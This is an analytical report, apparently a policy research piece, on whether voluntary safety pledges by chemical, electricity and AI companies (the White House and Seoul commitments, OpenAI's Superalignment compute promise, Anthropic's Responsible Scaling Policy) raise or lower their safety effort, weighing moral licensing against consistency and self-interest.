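The most plausible explanation for the conflict is who got the credit. List and Momeni's employer promised to donate to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Burbano and Chiles point out that in the 2017 version of List and Momeni's paper, the main results were statistically significant only when the announcement included those words, which gave the workers part of the credit for the donation. In a separate survey of about 200 full-time American employees, Burbano and Chiles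 found that people who read about an employer's good works felt worse about lying to it, but were no more likely to feel that they were doing good themselves.

This explanation still needs a direct test, because one wording can produce a significant result and another a non-significant one even when the two effects are nearly the same size. The tasks differed too, since List and Momeni measured shirking and Burbano and Chiles measured false reports. Sincerity may also matter. In the survey, an employer's good works reduced people's stated willingness to lie only if they believed the employer really was doing good.

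If credit does explain the difference, how an AI company announces a pledge to its staff could matter. Congratulating employees on a commitment they have all made would be closer to List and Momeni's design, while presenting the commitment as a standard the company has to meet would be closer to Burbano and Chiles's.

The honour code is the closest thing to an AI pledge in either experiment, and its result fits the consistency view. But the conditions favoured consistency, because the same person signed the code and faced the temptation to break it, the code applied directly to the task, and the job was short. At an AI company, an executive signs the pledge and other people do the testing, sometimes years later.

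Burbano and Chiles also found one result that fits licensing. Workers who reported volunteering for charities misreported more calls than those who did not. But the researchers relied on workers' own reports of volunteering, and workers who misreport calls may well misreport volunteering too.

### Executives and company records

The closest real case to the worry about AI pledges is that of the oil company BP. In 2008 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, announced that its safety record was among the best in the industry, and the company trained its staff in safety. In 2010 managers missed warning signs at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and the explosion that followed killed 11 people. Nealon uses this story in a University of California article to introduce research on whether companies commonly follow good conduct with bad.

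In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied 49 Fortune 500 companies. Those that had behaved more responsibly later behaved more irresponsibly, with roughly one harmful action for every five good ones, according to Nealon. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a public display of being moral. Ormiston and Wong argue that good works give leaders moral credits, which they use up by treating employees, customers or the public worse.

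Such a correlation has several other possible explanations. A company with more factories and staff has more opportunities to do both good and harm. Ormiston and Wong also studied only companies whose chief executives received a fair amount of press coverage, and reporters who follow a company closely will find more of its good deeds and more of its scandals. Even when the good works came first, they may not have led to the harm, because a company that knows it has a problem may start doing good works before the public finds out. This last explanation fits the interests view.

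*Managerial Moral Self-Regulation and the Microfoundations of Corporate Social (Ir)Responsibility*, a more recent study in *Organization Science*, uses far more data, with 7,412 observations. The researchers compared each company's social performance score with a target based on its own past scores and those of similar companies. Companies above their target did less good and more harm the following year. Companies below it did the opposite, which the researchers call moral cleansing.

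One version of the analysis based each company's target only on its own history. In that version, each point above the target was associated with a drop of about 0.06 points in the next year's score for good conduct and a rise of about 0.25 points in the score for harmful conduct. The pattern also appeared when the researchers measured harm with a separate index built from news reports, regulators' statements and other public sources.

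Some of this would happen even if no manager felt licensed. Suppose two companies both deserve a score of 60 every year, but luck and measurement error move each year's score by up to 10 points. One scores 70 this year and the other scores 50. Next year both will probably score closer to 60, so the first will seem to have slackened and the second to have made amends. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it produces the same two-sided pattern as licensing and cleansing.

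The researchers also report two results that regression to the mean does not explain so easily. The decline after a good year was steeper under chief executives who valued achievement and control, though for harmful conduct the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The decline was weaker at companies with more short-term investors, who leave executives less freedom to act on their own feelings. Both suggest that the chief executive's psychology plays some part, but personal values and types of investor tend to be correlated with many other features of a company.

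Both studies also measure good deeds companies had already done. Voluntary programmes are more like AI pledges, because companies join them by making a promise.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's best-known voluntary programme, Responsible Care, was a response to falling public trust. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, therefore launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

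Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to reduce waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks had much the same structure before any law required them.

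King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories have to file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility as follows:

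relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size and type

Larger and better-known companies, and those that polluted more than others in their line of business, were more likely to be members. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies, but that check relies on the few companies that joined or left. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not help.

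They also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990 onwards, companies outside Responsible Care cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. The interpretation depends on why non-members sped up. If public anger was pushing every chemical company to do more, members would have sped up too without the programme. In that case, membership reduced their effort even though their pace did not slow.

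King and Lenox suggest that the programme may instead have directed attention to companies that had not joined. If so, those companies are a poor guide to what members would have done without the programme, and the interests view predicts the members' steady pace.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) did more to address the selection problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, a method that requires finding something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't directly affect pollution at the plant in question.

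Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains one version of the method. When a company joins Responsible Care, all its plants join. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strong local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do that work anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can then compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join.

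On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel three to four years of that decline.

This is the strongest evidence in any industry that making a voluntary promise can lower effort. If the interests view were right, members would have polluted about as much as they would have outside the programme, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that they polluted more. However, the result depends heavily on their statistical adjustments. Without them, the programme would look very successful, because the working paper reports that air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members during the 1990s and by only 2.6% a year among non-members.

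The estimates also changed between versions. The working paper, which covered fewer plants, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7% to 9% in only some analyses. The published version found an increase of 15.1%. Neither version found a benefit from membership, but the size of the harm remains uncertain.

One weakness of the method is that it assumes pressure on the New Jersey plant affects pollution in Louisiana only by making the company more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger recognise that this assumption would fail if the company used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, which would make the programme look better than it was. A company might also move its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, which would make the programme look worse than it was. They tested their assumptions statistically, but such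 tests cannot rule out every connection between plants that share an owner.

Even if membership did raise pollution, emissions data can't show why. Managers may have felt that they had done their part, or membership may have protected their firms' reputations well enough that extra effort no longer seemed worthwhile. Either would count as licensing, though the second fits the programme's history better, because the industry created Responsible Care to repair its reputation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention a third possibility, that regulators inspect members less often. Pollution would then rise because of weaker enforcement, not moral licensing.

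Responsible Care also covered more than pollution. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have improved more in areas the study did not measure, and they suggest that later research look at worker accidents. Accidents are closer to what AI developers promise to prevent than routine emissions are, and they are harder to hide. If reputation drives licensing, a company could prevent more accidents while letting its less visible pollution rise.

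Responsible Care may not be typical either. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, while others found no benefit. They place both of these studies of Responsible Care among those that found programmes counterproductive.

### Adding outside inspectors

From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The results above come from earlier years, when companies assessed themselves, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without outside certification.

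King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry runs to improve safety at its power plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Unlike the chemical industry's association, it could turn to a government regulator when a member resisted. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down.

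This fits the interests view, because the regulator made neglect expensive. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers. AI developers compete much more fiercely, and an inspector without similar power behind it might achieve less.

### Climate Challenge

American electricity companies made a similar promise about climate change in the 1990s, and researchers have distinguished the companies that signed at the start from those that signed later. In 1993 President Clinton announced a plan to return the country's greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was also considering limits on emissions, with tradable permits. The electricity industry and the Department of Energy responded with Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme that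 ran from 1995 to 2000.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, conclude that the industry's main aim was to avoid regulation. The Department of Energy encouraged this hope by stating on the programme's website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each company chose its own target and reported its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports but did not punish companies that missed their targets, and companies could leave at any time.

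Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 electricity companies that together produced 61% of the country's electricity. They counted companies that signed at the official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners and those that signed afterwards as late joiners. Vice President Al Gore attended the ceremony, and the companies that signed there had also helped to design the programme.

| | Emissions cuts compared with companies that never joined |
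|---|---|
| Early joiners | Significantly larger |
| Late joiners | No significant difference |
| All participants together | No significant difference |

The early joiners promised in public, before senior officials, to cut emissions, and then cut them by more than companies that had promised nothing. This fits the consistency view, but the early joiners might have made the same cuts without signing. They had done more to reduce emissions before the programme began, and they faced stronger political pressure in their home states. They were also better known, so campaigners and regulators were more likely to check on them.

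The late joiners fit the interests view. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined Climate Challenge. Signing required very little of a company and let it avoid such criticism, which is the decoupling described earlier.

If signing led to moral licensing, signers should have cut their emissions by less than similar companies that never signed. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found no such shortfall, even among late joiners, whose promises were the emptiest. Their non-significant result doesn't rule out a small shortfall, because emissions vary a great deal between electricity companies.

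The campaign against Virginia Power also complicates the comparison, as it does for Responsible Care. If criticism of companies outside the programme pushed them to cut emissions, the programme may have achieved more than the comparison suggests. Something similar could happen with AI pledges, because a company that refuses to sign is easy to criticise.

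## What companies did after the White House and Seoul commitments

Researchers could judge Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, because American factories had to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. AI developers file no comparable reports on their safety work. Outsiders mostly know what the companies choose to publish, which limits what anyone can conclude about the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

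### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, and scored all 16 signers, including Apple, which joined a year after the first seven. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase required. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

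| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Support safety teams and research, protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about dangers with companies and governments | 53% |
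| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to draw out dangerous behavior | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about it | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | Protect the weights from theft, including by staff | 23% |

The overall average, given earlier as 52%, is 53% or 54% in other versions of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the scoring period ended.

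The abstract gives a lower average for model-weight security, 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The figures differ because the abstract counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, as a zero. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models.

Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Companies that joined Climate Challenge early also did better than those that joined late, and they too had started ahead.

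Signing early may matter less than being a leading developer. Six of the seven July signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September.

### What earns a point

The companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to spot employees or contractors who might steal model weights. Wang and colleagues awarded the point only if they found evidence that the programme covered the company's models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its safety framework lists an insider risk programme among its security measures. OpenAI got zero because the researchers found no evidence of one. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but it also got zero because the researchers found no clear evidence that it used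 the service to protect its own AI systems.

A company can therefore earn the point by mentioning a weak programme in a policy document, but gets nothing for an excellent programme that it keeps secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since thieves could use a detailed account of how a company watches for them. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies also never promised to publish evidence that they were complying.

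The same rule lowers the scores for red-teaming. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal exercises but got no point for them, because it did not disclose whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. When Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers in 2024 what they had done, six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had made progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information and rewarding outside reports.

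Elsewhere the scoring is generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there. Observers also disagreed about OpenAI's bug bounty. Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks for third-party reporting, partly because they took the bounty to cover problems with its models, but Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer in July 2024 that it excluded them.

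The scores are also a poor guide to how thorough the work was. OpenAI scored highest, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed through its internal tests of the model GPT-4o in a single week.

Even perfectly accurate scores would not show whether signing changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before July 2023, so a company at 80% might have risen from 40% or fallen from 90%. Their automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so work done in the months before signing could also earn points. They scored only companies that had signed. They recommend that future signers report publicly on their actions, partly to show whether the pledge changed what they did.

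A score of zero also does not always mean that a company broke its promise. The September text covered only models more powerful than the signer's own best, and the July text was even narrower. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not the commitments covered it. For Microsoft, they chose Phi-4, a small model that did not lead the industry.

The scores suggest that signers kept vague promises more consistently than precise ones, the opposite of what Monin and Miller's reasoning suggested. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research, a very vague promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the commitment's list, which includes a model's ability to copy itself. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for that ability, though Meta said it tested for autonomous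 cyber skills, which could be a precursor. This is weak evidence against Monin and Miller, because vague promises are easier to satisfy.

### Visible and hidden work

As might be expected, companies did better on commitments where the public can see the result. By a rough grouping, four of the commitments naturally produce something public: watermarking, public reporting, third-party reporting and work on society's greatest challenges. Companies earned 62% of the available points on these and 43% on the other four, which they mostly carry out internally or share the results of privately.

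About half of that gap comes from watermarking, where companies that do not generate audio or images usually got full marks automatically. Without watermarking, the score for the visible commitments falls to 52%.

All three views of pledges can explain the remaining gap, because each allows for companies doing better on visible work than on hidden work. The views differ over whether hidden work falls after signing (licensing), rises (consistency) or stays the same (interests), and one set of scores from the end of 2024 is not enough to tell which happened. The scoring rule alone could also produce the gap, because work done in private leaves fewer public documents.

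Comparing items within the public reporting commitment avoids part of this problem, since every item there is a disclosure. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses they prohibited. But only five reported safety tests for severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, and only five reported adversarial testing results. Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for describing capabilities. It gives them less reason to publish alarming test results, so this pattern fits the interests view best. However, some companies may have reported less because they ran fewer tests.

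### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

Outsiders can check the main Seoul promise more easily, because each company agreed to publish a particular document by a set date. The deadline was 10 February 2025, at the Paris summit, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology.

In the eight-paragraph Seoul text kept by AGORA, companies agreed to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, give examples and explain how they chose that level. Each company must set out how it will keep risks below that level and what it will do if a model exceeds it. The companies also promised to invest in better safeguards, provide "sufficient resources" to carry out their plans,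 report publicly and explain any role for outsiders.

The companies left themselves room to change their approaches, as long as they explain the changes publicly, and to withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm. The Seoul text also restates all eight White House commitments in shorter form. Nine of the original 16 Seoul signers had already made those commitments in 2023.

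According to METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, so they had partly fulfilled the main promise before making it. The UK government allowed for this when it announced that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". OpenAI pointed to its existing framework in its progress report before the Paris summit. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the promise to publish had almost no depth for these three companies, although the promise to hold back a dangerous model might still have had some.

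Four more companies later joined the original 16. The table is based on successive versions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks.

| First published a framework | Signers |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft only) |
| Between March and December 2025 | Nvidia |
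| Not by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not count either document as a framework for managing severe risks.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent count, from December 2025. By then, 12 of the 20 signers had published a framework and eight had not, only one fewer than in March. Later counts will be harder to interpret because California's SB 53 now applies to the largest developers whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments.

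Seven of the original 16 signers published their first framework after signing, and several did so within days of the deadline. The timing suggests that the pledge affected at least the publication dates, as the consistency view predicts. Some might have written a framework anyway, since regulators and customers were starting to ask for one.

Ten companies, counting Nvidia, signed both pledges, which allows a crude test of whether keeping one pledge licenses neglect of the next. The eight that published a Seoul framework had averaged 68% on the White House commitments, while IBM and Inflection, which did not publish one, averaged 45%. If keeping the first pledge had licensed companies to neglect the second, the high scorers should have been the ones to skip the framework.

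Two companies are a very small comparison group, though, and a company that takes safety seriously will tend to do well on both pledges. The measures also overlap slightly, because OpenAI's White House score includes a point for its framework.

### How good the frameworks are

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 developers. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54%, about three times the median of around 18%.

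The evaluation found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do, judge whether its plans were adequate, or tell whether it had kept them. This may be partly because experts have not agreed on what a framework should require. METR (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues cite an Oxford comparison that found the frameworks increasingly share a structure but differ in how specific they are, and seldom draw on what other industries know about managing risk.

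The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in February 2025 by checking whether each original signer had met every part of the Seoul promise. It found that most had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. It also called on governments and civil society to prevent companies from gaining a good reputation through promises they don't keep.

Low ratings don't show that signing reduced effort either. A developer that had no framework in 2023 and published one rated 18% in 2025 has still promised more than before. The ratings are also based on what the documents contain, and a company might do much more or much less than its framework requires.

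### Comparing signers with similar non-signers

A fairer test of what signing does would follow signers and similar non-signers over the same period:

effect of signing = (signers after − signers before) − (non-signers after − non-signers before)

Subtracting the change among non-signers from the change among signers removes influences that affected everyone, such as more capable models or growing public concern. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody signed.

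The lists of frameworks allow a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul pledge and those that did not. All 12 companies that Zhang and colleagues count as having published a framework are signers, so by that count no non-signer had published one at any point in the period.

| | With a framework in May 2024 | With a framework in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original signers outside China (15 companies) | 3 | 10 |
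| Chinese signers, including two that joined later (3 companies) | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese non-signers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | 0 | 0 |

Outside China, the share of original signers with a framework rose from 20% to 67%, while the share of non-signers stayed at zero. At face value, signing raised the share by 47 percentage points. But few leading developers outside China refused to sign, so there are few suitable companies to compare the signers with. Six companies signed the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most do not compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, so they had less reason to write a framework.

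The Chinese signers and non-signers are better matched, and signing made no visible difference among them. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, and rivals that didn't sign published none either. However, those rivals were among the 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, that signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The comparison is therefore between two pledges, only one of which required a published framework.

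Published documents also leave out work that companies keep private. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without disclosing the results. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

Even with better matches, this comparison would mainly show whether companies wrote the document they had promised. Moral licensing should appear in work that a pledge doesn't specify or that outsiders can't see, such as how many weeks a company spends testing each model, or what share of its staff and computing power goes to safety. Companies rarely publish these figures, but a regulator could require companies to report them for the years before and after each pledge.

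The White House commitments would suit such a study because Apple signed a year after the first seven companies. If signing lowers effort, safety work at those seven should have grown more slowly than at Apple between July 2023 and July 2024, and Apple's safety work should have grown more slowly after it signed. The evidence would be weak, because Apple is only one company and its business differs so much from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 would add little, since they signed only two months after the first seven.

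## What became of companies' own safety promises

Companies have also made safety promises on their own initiative. People who worked on two of these promises, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, have described what happened inside the companies. The public scores for the White House and Seoul commitments could not capture this.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and this team was to find out how to do that for systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

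In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other groups. Citing half a dozen anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

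Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on terms that nobody had settled. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. The table shows what share of the July 2023 computing power each reading would have provided. The last row assumes the shares for the four years add up to 20%.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
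|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

Under the last interpretation, a team that received 2% in its first year was on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem, not specifically to the team, and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted computing power used for this work elsewhere in the company. Kahn's sources described only what the Superalignment team received.

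The promise also became less demanding as the company grew, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described an approach that emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work on future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm rather than keep them isolated.

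The public promise of 20% apparently didn't help the team much in arguments about chips, though the consistency view predicts that it should have. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win those arguments, and he lost it after voting to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Five of them said the shortages then got worse. This fits the interests view, since internal politics seems to have mattered more than the promise. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start, which would also fit a company that made the promise for publicity, or one whose managers relaxed after announcing it.

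As with Firms A and B, whether licensing occurred depends on how much OpenAI would have devoted to alignment research without the promise. Kahn's sources did not say how much the company had planned to devote before July 2023, so the promise may have raised or lowered its effort, even if the company broke it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Each level paired dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

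Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would have security good enough that attackers without state backing were unlikely to steal the model weights. It also promised not to release the model until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe. If it became able to build models before it could meet these requirements, it committed to pause training, delay release, or both.

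In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the drafting of that version of the policy, says he believes Anthropic's models resist attempts to get around these blocks ("jailbreaks") better than they would have without something very much like the policy. This is one of the few direct statements from inside an AI company about how much it would have done on safety without such a policy.

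He attributes the effect to how companies work. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks requires cooperation from engineers, customer staff and outside partners, many of whom have other priorities. A public goal gave them a reason to help. Anthropic had also published a report explaining its safeguards, and when staff considered weakening one, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The engineer in the third section does much the same when she quotes a promise to her manager.

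Karnofsky helped devise this type of policy in 2023, so he has reason to see it as a success. A critic commenting on his post estimated that people could jailbreak virtually any model with about ten hours of effort, a minor inconvenience to anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The critic admitted to only about five hours' thought on the question. If the estimate is right, the policy increased Anthropic's effort without making the public much safer.

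The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to put more work into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems at once. He worries that the company may have neglected many small, less glamorous security improvements as a result. That would be competition for staff time, which Hong and colleagues' model leaves out, rather than moral licensing.

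### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the strongest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

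Competition was a common theme in these reasons. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky also cites the pressure that pledges put on the people who make them. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the matching safeguards by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it heavily enough to have a similar effect. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

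Work on the next level of safeguards also lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3. The goals were so distant that staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the deadline would not come soon. Karnofsky concludes that a public target increases effort when it is ambitious but achievable.

The pressure he describes is different from moral licensing, in which a manager would think that the company had already done enough. Under this pressure, a manager would be tempted to avoid an accurate test result because it might stop the company's work. Praising the company less for making the promise would not help, because the danger would come from what the company might have to give up to keep it.

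A compliance score would also fail to show that Anthropic removed its promise to pause, because it did so before any model clearly required a pause. Downs and colleagues' argument would predict this, since the pause was the most demanding part of the policy and no outsider could enforce it. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had managed to introduce at reasonable cost.

The interests view can easily explain events after the fact, so predictions deserve more weight. Gallagher cites one from July 2024, in which Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and suppliers of computing power behind expensive models would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. About a year and a half later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing competition as one reason.

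### What replaced it

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company does not treat as binding but will publicly grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and describe the safeguards in place.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be open about what it will do than to make a promise it would not keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the new documents because no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

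Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought heavy public scrutiny. Anthropic would face less if it admitted in a report that the risk is too high and then justified the release. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

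Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. Outsiders could then have compared that figure with past spending to see whether the company was trying harder, which would have fixed one of the problems with earlier pledges.

Other critics were more concerned about trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter article about the change, includes the argument that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still be held accountable for breaking promises. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. The critic who commented on his post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past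 the Sirens.

### Clauses for when a rival goes ahead

Anthropic's pledge to pause was never completely unconditional. When METR first proposed policies of this kind in 2023, it suggested that a developer could keep the option to continue if its rivals' work had become unacceptably dangerous and the developer had exhausted every other way to prevent the danger. A developer that continued would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

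Anthropic wrote a narrower exception at first and widened it later. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison of the versions.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | What Anthropic may do if rivals lack safeguards |
|---|---|
| First (September 2023) | Loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Second (October 2024) | Lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection; it would then press the US government to act |
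| Third (February 2026) | Start from a lower level of safeguards, and add stronger ones if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead |

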